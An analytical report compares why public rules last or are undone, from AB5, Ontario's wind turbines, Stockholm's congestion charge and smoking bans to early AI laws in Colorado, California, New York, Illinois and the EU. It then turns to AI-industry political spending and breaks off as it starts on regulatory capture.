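California's AB5 is a labour law, but it shows what companies can do after losing in both the courts and the legislature. Under AB5, a worker is an employee, with rights such as a minimum wage and overtime pay, unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. The state's supreme court adopted this test in 2018, and the legislature put it into law in 2019.

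The law cost the most for companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, which treated their drivers as independent contractors. But some freelance writers and musicians, who had never asked for the law's protection, also lost work because clients did not want to risk having to employ them. In September 2020 the legislature exempted many of these occupations, which left the companies with fewer potential allies.

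The companies had already bypassed the legislature by writing Proposition 22, a ballot measure that made their drivers independent contractors again, with some guaranteed pay and money for health insurance. They spent more than $200 million on the campaign, about ten times what its opponents spent. Uber and Lyft also threatened to suspend service in California after a judge ordered them to treat drivers as employees.

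About 59 percent of voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority, so a temporary defeat for AB5's supporters became very hard to reverse. The state supreme court upheld the measure in 2024. AB5 still applies to industries that did not win an exemption, including trucking.

Many voters used these apps and had reason to fear higher prices or longer waits, and some drivers wanted to stay independent, so the result does not show that the companies bought the election. But without the companies' money, the question would probably never have been on the ballot.

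### Ontario's wind turbines

In 2009, Premier Dalton McGuinty's Liberal government in Ontario, Canada, passed the Green Energy Act to help replace coal power. The act expanded a feed-in tariff, which guarantees producers of renewable energy a fixed price under a long contract. It also took away local governments' power to block wind farms. McGuinty later said that local control would have "driven a stake through the heart" of the programme.

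People who lived near the turbines had, or expected to have, problems that others did not. They worried about noise, the view, house prices and their health, although scientific studies did not support the health fears. More than 50 groups formed to oppose the turbines, and 78 municipalities passed non-binding resolutions against them. Yet in a 2010 poll, 90 percent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region.

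Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, measured how many votes the Liberals lost because of the turbines. Comparing places with and without turbines would normally be misleading, because governments and companies often avoid places likely to resist. In Ontario, however, communities could not refuse a project, and developers went where the wind was strong and landowners would sign a lease. Turbine placement was therefore close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide people into groups almost as a researcher would.

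She studied 6,186 voting precincts, with about 350 voters each, in the 26 districts where developers had proposed wind farms. By the 2011 election, 184 of the precincts had a proposed or operating turbine and 52 had an operating one. Her main model is

Yᵢₜ = α + γᵢ + δₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ is the Liberal share of the vote in precinct i at election t. The constant α is a baseline, γᵢ captures whatever is always different about that precinct, and δₜ captures changes that affected every precinct in that election. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the precinct had a turbine and 0 if it did not, so β is the effect of the turbine. The last term, εᵢₜ, is everything else.

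Suppose, using invented figures, that the Liberals fell from 42 to 35 percent in precincts without turbines and from 40 to 25 percent in precincts with them. The first group lost 7 points and the second lost 15, so the model would attribute the extra 8 points to the turbines. That estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without any turbines. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel before most of the turbines arrived.

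Stokes found that the Liberals lost about 4 to 5 points in precincts with a proposed turbine and 8 to 10 points in those with an operating one. The losses extended about three kilometres from the turbines. As a check, she used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, and estimated a loss of about 8 points within three kilometres of a proposal. Wind strength did not predict the Liberal vote in 2003, before the policy existed, so windy places were not already hostile to the party.

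Voters also seem to have blamed the party responsible. The federal Liberal Party, which had nothing to do with the policy, lost only about a quarter as much support near the turbines as the provincial party did. Turnout rose by about two percentage points in precincts with a turbine proposal, but most of the provincial party's loss probably came from voters switching parties.

The total was about 6,050 votes. The Liberals fell one seat short of a majority in 2011, and newspapers blamed the turbines. Stokes thinks the turbines may not have changed the result in any district. Even so, the government froze new wind projects in 2012, and a Progressive Conservative government repealed the act in 2018. Anger about electricity prices had also grown by then, so the turbines alone do not explain the repeal.

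The freeze shows the risk for governments of relying on polls. A small group of voters changed policy because they lived close together and cared a lot, while the supportive majority had little reason to vote on the issue. But wind farms do not always lose votes for the party that supports them. Research on American congressional elections found that Democrats, the party more favourable to wind power, gained about 1.7 points for every 100 megawatts of turbines. The results may differ because many American communities could refuse a project, while Ontario's could not.

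### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre, although its Social Democratic mayor, Annika Billström, had promised not to introduce a charge. After the 2002 election, the small Green Party demanded one in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Harvard's *Congestion Charging in Stockholm* (2020) describes how Billström saved face by calling the charge a trial and scheduling a referendum for after people had experienced it.

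Drivers in Stockholm paid a congestion charge of 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the hour, each time they crossed the zone boundary. The centre-right parties opposed the charge in a joint platform before the 2006 election, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016). *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that opinion became more hostile between the decision and the start of the trial, when about two-thirds of people opposed the charge.

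During Stockholm's 2006 congestion-charging trial, traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth. *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) concluded that the change in public attitudes depended on people being able to notice the shorter journey times. In the last poll of the trial, 54 percent supported it. The trial ended in July, so residents could compare it with several weeks without the charge before they voted in September.

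Stockholm voted to keep the congestion charge by 52 or 53 percent, depending on how blank ballots are counted. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and *The Stockholm congestion charging system* reports that a majority of votes across the county went against the charge. But most of the municipalities where polls showed more support did not hold a vote, so the county total overstated opposition in the region.

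The centre-right parties won the national election held on the same day. They could have used the county result to end the charge, but they brought it back in August 2007 and spent the revenue on roads, which made the charge easier for their own voters to accept. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that more than two-thirds of the population and all the political parties eventually supported it.

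An unpopular rule can last without a trial or a referendum win. Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in 2013 without a trial, and 57 percent of voters rejected it in an advisory referendum the next year. The city kept it anyway, largely because it needed the money for a rail tunnel and other transport projects. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* found that support in both Stockholm and Gothenburg rose after the charges began, then slipped slightly after later revisions. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, however, reports that support rose in Stockholm but fell in Gothenburg. A trial and a vote may therefore help a rule win acceptance.

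### Smoke-free laws

In March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. The government had announced the ban in January 2003 and presented it as protection for bar staff, who could not avoid their customers' smoke. It did not run a trial or hold a referendum.

The smoking ban required smokers to go outside, and pub owners expected to lose business. Their associations campaigned against the ban and some owners threatened to defy it, but trade unions supported it because it protected their members. Nearly everyone obeyed the ban when it took effect.

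Geoffrey Fong, a psychologist who studies tobacco policy, and his colleagues interviewed smokers in Ireland and the United Kingdom before Ireland's smoking ban and about nine months after it began. The share of Irish smokers who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13 percent to 46 percent, and 83 percent said the law was a good thing. This is stronger evidence than a general poll would be, because the ban burdened smokers most. In the United Kingdom, where pubs still allowed smoking, people went on smoking in them.

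The change resembles the one in Stockholm, where people also disliked the idea more than the reality. The benefit was obvious right away, since the air was clear on the first evening and people's clothes didn't smell the next day. Smokers could also still smoke a few metres away, whereas saccharin users would have had no such alternative.

The Netherlands extended its smoking ban to bars in 2008, and many owners of small bars refused to enforce it. The government later exempted small bars with no employees, whose owners had argued that there were no staff to protect. The exemption ended after the Dutch supreme court ruled against it in 2014.

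### Comparing the cases

| Rule | Visibility of the cost | Visibility of the benefit | Trial or public vote | Organised losers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seat-belt interlock | High, at every start | Low, except in a crash | Neither | Few at first; mostly individual motorists | Congress repealed it after about a year |
| Saccharin ban | High, because users had no substitute | Low | Neither | Diet-food and drinks companies, diabetes groups | Congress blocked it |
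| Canada's consumer carbon charge | High, at the pump and on heating bills | Low, because many people missed the rebate | Neither, but it was an issue in elections | Conservative Party, several provinces | The government cut it to zero after six years |
| AB5 | High for companies and some freelancers, low for most voters | Low for most voters | Vote on Proposition 22 | App companies | Voters exempted app-based drivers; the rest remains |
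| Ontario's wind policy | High near turbines | Low | Neither | More than 50 local groups | Frozen after three years, then repealed |
| Stockholm's congestion charge | High for drivers | High, within weeks | Both | Centre-right parties, some suburbs | Still in force |
| Ireland's smoking ban | High for smokers and publicans | High, at once | Neither | Publicans' associations | Still in force |

Whether a rule's benefit was visible best matches whether it lasted. Somebody could see the cost in all seven cases, and both lasting rules had organised opponents, so neither visible costs nor organised opposition can explain by itself why some rules lasted and others were undone.

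But seven cases cannot establish a general pattern. These are well known because they involved either a humiliating repeal or a surprising change of heart. A random sample would consist mostly of dull safety standards, thousands of which have stayed in force without anyone noticing their benefits. It is also easier to call a benefit "visible" once we know that the public came to support the rule.

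Each case also had several possible causes at once. Stockholm had a trial, a referendum, shorter journeys and revenue to spend, and one city is not enough to tell how much each contributed. People there may also have changed their minds partly because they expected the charge to stay and saw no point in resenting it. In Canada, a hidden rebate, rising prices and a determined opposition party all worked against the charge.

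Two of these rules do not fit the pattern. The American ban on cyclamate had an invisible and possibly nonexistent benefit, but it lasted because consumers had another sweetener. The Swiss carbon tax has lasted since 2008 although hardly anyone knows about the rebate. But in a June 2021 referendum, after opponents focused their campaign on the law's cost, voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

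## What happened to the first AI laws after they were adopted?

Colorado repealed the first broad American AI law before any company had to obey it. The European Union postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act six days before it was due to take effect. The people and firms covered by these AI rules could therefore only argue about predictions, whereas Stockholm's drivers and Ireland's smokers could judge their new rules by living under them.

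California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. The 2025 law has applied to the largest AI developers since January 2026.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required companies that build these systems (developers) and organisations that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Most deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system at least once a year.

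Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, sponsored the bill and had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for the two states. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), from a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, reports that Connecticut's governor announced he would veto his state's bill as Colorado's neared its final votes. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also a Democrat, had his staff ask Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, which passed the House by 41 to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7.

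Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state laws that could hold back innovation. He asked everyone involved to fine-tune the act before it took effect in February 2026. The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had urged him to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

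A week after the signing, a group of trade associations thanked Polis for his doubts and told him that most of their own concerns "remain unaddressed" (AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024)). On June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself promised to revise the act. Their open letter, published by the State of Colorado (2024), said they would

- narrow the definition of AI to the riskiest systems;
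- put the duties on developers, and spare smaller companies that merely use AI inside ordinary software;
- replace advance disclosure with investigations after something has gone wrong;
- make the consumer's right of appeal a right to complain to the attorney general.

They also said they were open to delay. So four weeks after the act became law, its sponsor, the governor who signed it and the official who would enforce it had all said it would change. Companies that read the letter had good reason to wait before spending on compliance.

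### The delay

The revision took almost two years. Rodriguez tried and failed to amend the act in the 2025 regular session, and a last-minute attempt to postpone it also failed. Polis then added AI to the agenda of an August 2025 special session, which he had called mainly to close a state budget shortfall. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that Rodriguez was unhappy about the addition, but he brought a new, lighter bill.

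By the evening of Sunday, August 24, a deal with consumer advocates and the technology industry looked likely, but it collapsed overnight. Rodriguez had added an amendment that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a person harmed by a decision could recover all of her damages from either one. Technology companies refused, and Rodriguez told the Senate that they were "so unhappy" that they preferred the 2024 act to the compromise (Kiowa County Press). He then reduced his bill to a change in the date the act would take effect.

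The legislature passed the delay on August 26, at the end of the special session. The vote was 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate (The Colorado Sun, 2025). All but two of the members who voted no were Democrats, and several said the legislature was letting technology companies bully it. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the original act, took her name off the bill. Polis signed it two days later. The bill moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

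Organisations of school boards and school executives shared technology companies' worry about the cost, and said they could not afford to comply by February. The same fiscal note from Colorado Legislative Council Staff shows that state agencies disagreed about which of their systems the act covered. The Judicial Department thought the act applied to software that gives people on probation a risk score. It asked for seven full-time positions to deal with this and received half a position. Its request is better evidence of a real burden than a software company's forecast because a court system has no AI product to protect, though agencies often ask for more staff than they need.

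### xAI's lawsuit and the replacement

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's AI act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims, based on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. In its complaint, xAI accused Colorado of using the act to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026).

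The US Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. It objected mainly to an exception in the act, under which a company's use of AI did not count as discrimination if it was solely to widen the pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an assistant attorney general as saying that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

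Weiser agreed the same afternoon not to enforce the act temporarily. Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that the chief judge approved the department's request and Weiser's agreement within hours, and suspended the deadlines in the case. In *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, Scace (2026) instead describes a temporary restraining order dated April 27. In both accounts, the court stopped enforcement without deciding whether the act was constitutional.

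On May 1, a week after the standstill, Rodriguez introduced a replacement bill. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and that Polis signed it on May 14. Its cosponsors included several Republicans and Titone, who had fought the delay.

The lawsuit was probably not what killed the act. State leaders had promised to rewrite it almost two years before xAI sued, and legislators were under pressure to act because their 2026 session was about to end with the June 30 start date still in place. The standstill eased some of that pressure, because nobody would have enforced the old act that summer. The suit may still have strengthened industry's bargaining position in the final weeks.

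### Old and new duties in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning any technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output used in a decision about someone.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the duties apply | AI output assists the decision and could alter it | Output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
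| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same areas without legal services, and with a wide exemption for health care |
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Uses, limits, training data, tests for discrimination and steps to reduce it | Uses, limits, training data and instructions |
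| Public statement on managing discrimination risks | Developers and most deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Most deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after major changes | Removed |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
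| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's part in it, type and source of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the technology's role, with more detail on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, unless obvious | Not in this act |
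| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

The duties to look for and prevent discrimination are gone. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people who have already received a decision against them. For example, a landlord no longer has to check whether its screening software rejects too many Black applicants, but a rejected applicant can still find out that software played a part and ask for a person to review the decision.

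The 2026 act sets a higher standard for human reviewers than the 2024 act, which did not define human review. Reviewers now need training and the power to overrule the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply accept the system's output. The phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the right to human review, since a company could argue that reviewing thousands of rejected job applications would cost too much.

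Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and the 2026 act divides fault between developers and deployers according to what each did. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. The act does not create the joint liability that caused the deal to fail in August 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) also point to new accommodations for insurers, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices, which had weaker protections or none in the old act.

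The result only partly matches the promises in the June 2024 letter. The state narrowed the act and dropped most advance reporting. But deployers still have most of the remaining duties, and the old exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees has disappeared along with the duties it covered. A rejected applicant can still ask the company for a review, whereas the letter would have sent her to the attorney general. Consumer advocates therefore got more in 2026 than the governor had offered them two years earlier.

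### Rulemaking and litigation since May 2026

The 2026 act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It requires the attorney general to write detailed rules by then, after hearing from consumer advocates, developers, deployers and other regulators. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026), Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11 and asked whether the threshold for counting software as more than a minor factor should be low or high. The office published a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

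Business and consumer groups both wanted changes to the draft rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties began. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind anyone later. His objection is reasonable, because in November Colorado elected a new attorney general, Jena Griswold, who may enforce the law differently (Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*). EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups jointly asked for stronger rules.

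xAI's case was still open in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that it could delay the new act as well. But the new act contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exception, so much of the original complaint no longer has a target. (A federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed act, as Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports.) On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the new duties to begin on January 1.

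Enforcement may be limited when the rules take effect. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 for AI models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. He feared that these models could help someone kill many people or cause at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could have sued them.

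OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used. He sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed the bill.

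The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished its report in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and allow outside assessment. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protects employee whistleblowers. It does not require an outside audit or let the state stop a release.

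Three things changed between the veto and the signature. The process was more careful, the duties were lighter, and the politics had moved.

The expert group was politically useful, but it did not settle the dispute over the governor's objections. Newsom had complained about a law that covered only the largest models. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it was aimed even more narrowly at big companies. The group did give Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill from the same senator, and it gave Wiener a text that former opponents had helped to write.

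SB 53's lighter duties explain more of the drop in industry opposition. The bill left out nearly everything that OpenAI, Google and Meta had feared most, including the duty to withhold a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta spoke of it fairly warmly. Some trade associations still opposed it, but they no longer had the support of all the big developers.

Earlier political agreements had also made those duties less burdensome. By 2025 the leading developers had promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and most had published them. Several had also signed a European code of practice with similar commitments. SB 53 mostly turned the developers' promises into legal duties. A company has little reason to fight a rule it already follows, particularly when the rule also applies to its competitors.

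### New York and Illinois

New York is a useful comparison because it had no expert group. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, later faced a campaign funded by AI investors.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to amend it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass "chapter amendments" early the next year. Hochul wanted the act to follow California's AI law much more closely, but the sponsors kept some stricter terms.

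| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models that cost over $100 million | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those spending over $100 million on training | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
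| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act also set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Its duties start on January 1, 2027.

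New York adopted nearly the same law as California without its own year of expert consultation, which suggests that the content mattered more than the process. But the comparison is imperfect, because New York copied California's text and so benefited from the work behind it. Hochul could also tell companies that they would need only one compliance programme for both states.

Illinois went further than California. By September 2026, Governor J.B. Pritzker had signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires an independent audit every year, as 葉 mentions. SB 1047 would also have required audits, but California left them out of SB 53. If developers accept audits in Illinois, California may have had less need for a mild law than it seemed in 2025. It is too early to know whether they will, because the first attempt to weaken a law often comes shortly before it takes effect.

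### The EU's AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Its longest list of duties covers high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements before they sell it.

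The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

Industry's best argument for delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but does not specify the level. European standards bodies were supposed to fill in such details, and a company that followed their standards could presume that it complied. The bodies missed their deadline. Without the standards, a small maker of hiring software would have had to guess what the law required, then pay to redo the work if it guessed wrong. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for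 a two-year pause.

The Commission at first refused a delay, but in November 2025 it proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the amendment took effect on July 27 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The amendment also tightened the act by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

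More than 120 civil society organisations protested while the Commission was preparing the package, objecting both to the weaker protections and to the way the Commission was drafting them. The Commission had spent years consulting on the original act and had fully assessed its likely effects. It prepared the amendments in a few months without such an assessment, and bundled them with changes to data and privacy law. Parliament and the national governments then agreed quickly because the old duties would otherwise have started on August 2. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had committed maladministration in preparing other urgent proposals, including an earlier omnibus on corporate sustainability. That finding did not cover the AI package, but it shows that the complaint about the Commission's process was not merely tactical.

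A delay can also weaken the act permanently. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes the design significantly. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems, some of them for good.

Both sides were partly right. Companies could not reasonably comply with standards that did not yet exist, and a short delay tied to the standards' publication would have solved that problem. The Commission first proposed a delay of this kind, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible deadlines. The final amendment made those dates fixed, which gives companies certainty but delays the rules just as long even if the standards arrive early.

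### Biden's executive order

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, was made and undone faster than the other early AI rules. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold California later adopted. The order also told agencies to write standards and to control their own use of AI.

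Congress never voted on President Biden's executive order on AI. Republicans argued that Biden had stretched a law meant for wartime production, and in their 2024 platform they promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then, the Commerce Department had proposed but not finished a regulation to make the order's reporting requirement permanent.

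Some of the less visible work survived. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the 2024 White House budget office memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, which depended partly on the order. The new version calls the most sensitive uses "high-impact" and still requires agencies to test them, assess their effects, and give people a way to appeal. Few companies or voters had taken an interest in these rules, and officials of both parties needed a way to stop agencies from buying software that did not work.

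### Classifying the results

Repeal ends a rule's legal force. Dilution keeps the rule but weakens or removes some of its main duties. Delay changes only the starting date. Repair makes a rule clearer or easier to follow without giving up much protection. A rule survives if its main duties still apply.

| Rule | Result by December 2026 | Best explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Delay, then repeal; in substance dilution with some repair | Compliance cost, with lobbying over liability |
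| California's SB 53 | Survival | Light duties that large developers mostly met already |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Delay | Compliance cost, made worse by missing standards |
| EU AI Act, bans and general-purpose models | Survival | Narrower duties that had already begun |
| Biden's order, reporting by developers | Repeal | Change of president |
| Biden's order, agencies' own use of AI | Dilution | Change of president, but a continuing need for rules |
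| New York's RAISE Act | Dilution with some repair | Lobbying, and the governor's wish to match California |
| Illinois's 2026 act | Survival so far | Too new to test |

SB 1047 is missing because it never became law, so nothing formal was lost when Newsom vetoed it.

Cost and lobbying are hard to separate because companies lobby about costs, but the duties that were removed offer some evidence. Colorado's legislature removed the programmes, assessments and reports that take the most staff time, and kept cheap notices. Schools and courts had also complained about the burden. Both facts fit an explanation based on cost. But companies rejected the August 2025 compromise over liability, even though it would have reduced their paperwork, so lobbying seems to have decided that outcome. In New York, the removed duty would have cost a careful developer nothing until it had a dangerous model to release.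 Companies wanted to keep control over whether to release such a model, so compliance cost explains little of the change.

Loss of legitimacy is the explanation with the least evidence. It could be the main cause only if companies or citizens had stopped believing that these governments had the right to bind them. xAI and the Justice Department did argue that Colorado had no right to impose its act, but by then the state had been planning to replace it for almost two years. Most trade associations asked for later dates, narrower definitions and less liability, which are requests people make of an authority they accept. The strongest complaints about unfair procedure came from supporters of the original rules, who saw Colorado's legislators and the European Commission weaken those rules in a hurry.

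## Who has turned against AI rules: companies, politicians or the public?

The best-funded opposition to state AI laws comes from a small number of technology investors and executives. The Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress also want to override many of these laws. But in polls, Americans of both parties worry about AI and favour rules for it, although few seem to vote on the issue.

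Technology companies also disagree with each other about AI rules. Anthropic has given money to a campaign for stricter rules, and in 2026 the two sides spent more than $20 million on the race for one congressional seat in Manhattan.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, launched it in August 2025 with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, 2026). Other donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*,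 2026). The donors journalists name include OpenAI's president and investors but not OpenAI itself, though journalists often call the super PAC OpenAI's side of the fight.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April. The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* says its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, who used to work for the Democrats Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

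Leading the Future argues that the country needs a single national AI framework, and that differing state laws will slow American companies and help China. This is partly right, because a frontier developer normally offers the same model in every state. The strictest state can therefore in effect set the rules for everyone, and voters in Texas have no say in California's laws. That is a reason for Congress to pass a good federal law, but it doesn't justify removing the state laws first. The state laws that apply to frontier developers also differ less than Leading the Future implies, because New York copied much of California's law.

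The group supports New York's RAISE Act in its weaker, amended form, and Vlasto cites this support as proof that the group is not against state laws in general.

### Public First and Anthropic

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the rival network, Public First, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Public First also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million.

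Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and pointed to the large sums going to opponents of regulation (NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026)). It required the group to spend the gift on educating the public about AI policy, not on elections. That condition probably matters less than it seems, because the gift can free the group's other money for campaigning. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the group gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC in its network in a single reporting period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

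Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so voters cannot find out who else is paying. Its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google.

Public First defends state laws against attempts to override them. But Carson accepts that it would be natural for a comprehensive federal law to preempt them. Both networks also want to protect children online. They therefore disagree mainly about how much Congress must offer before it overrides the states' rules.

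### Charges of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules or regulators to its own advantage. Each side accuses the other of it.

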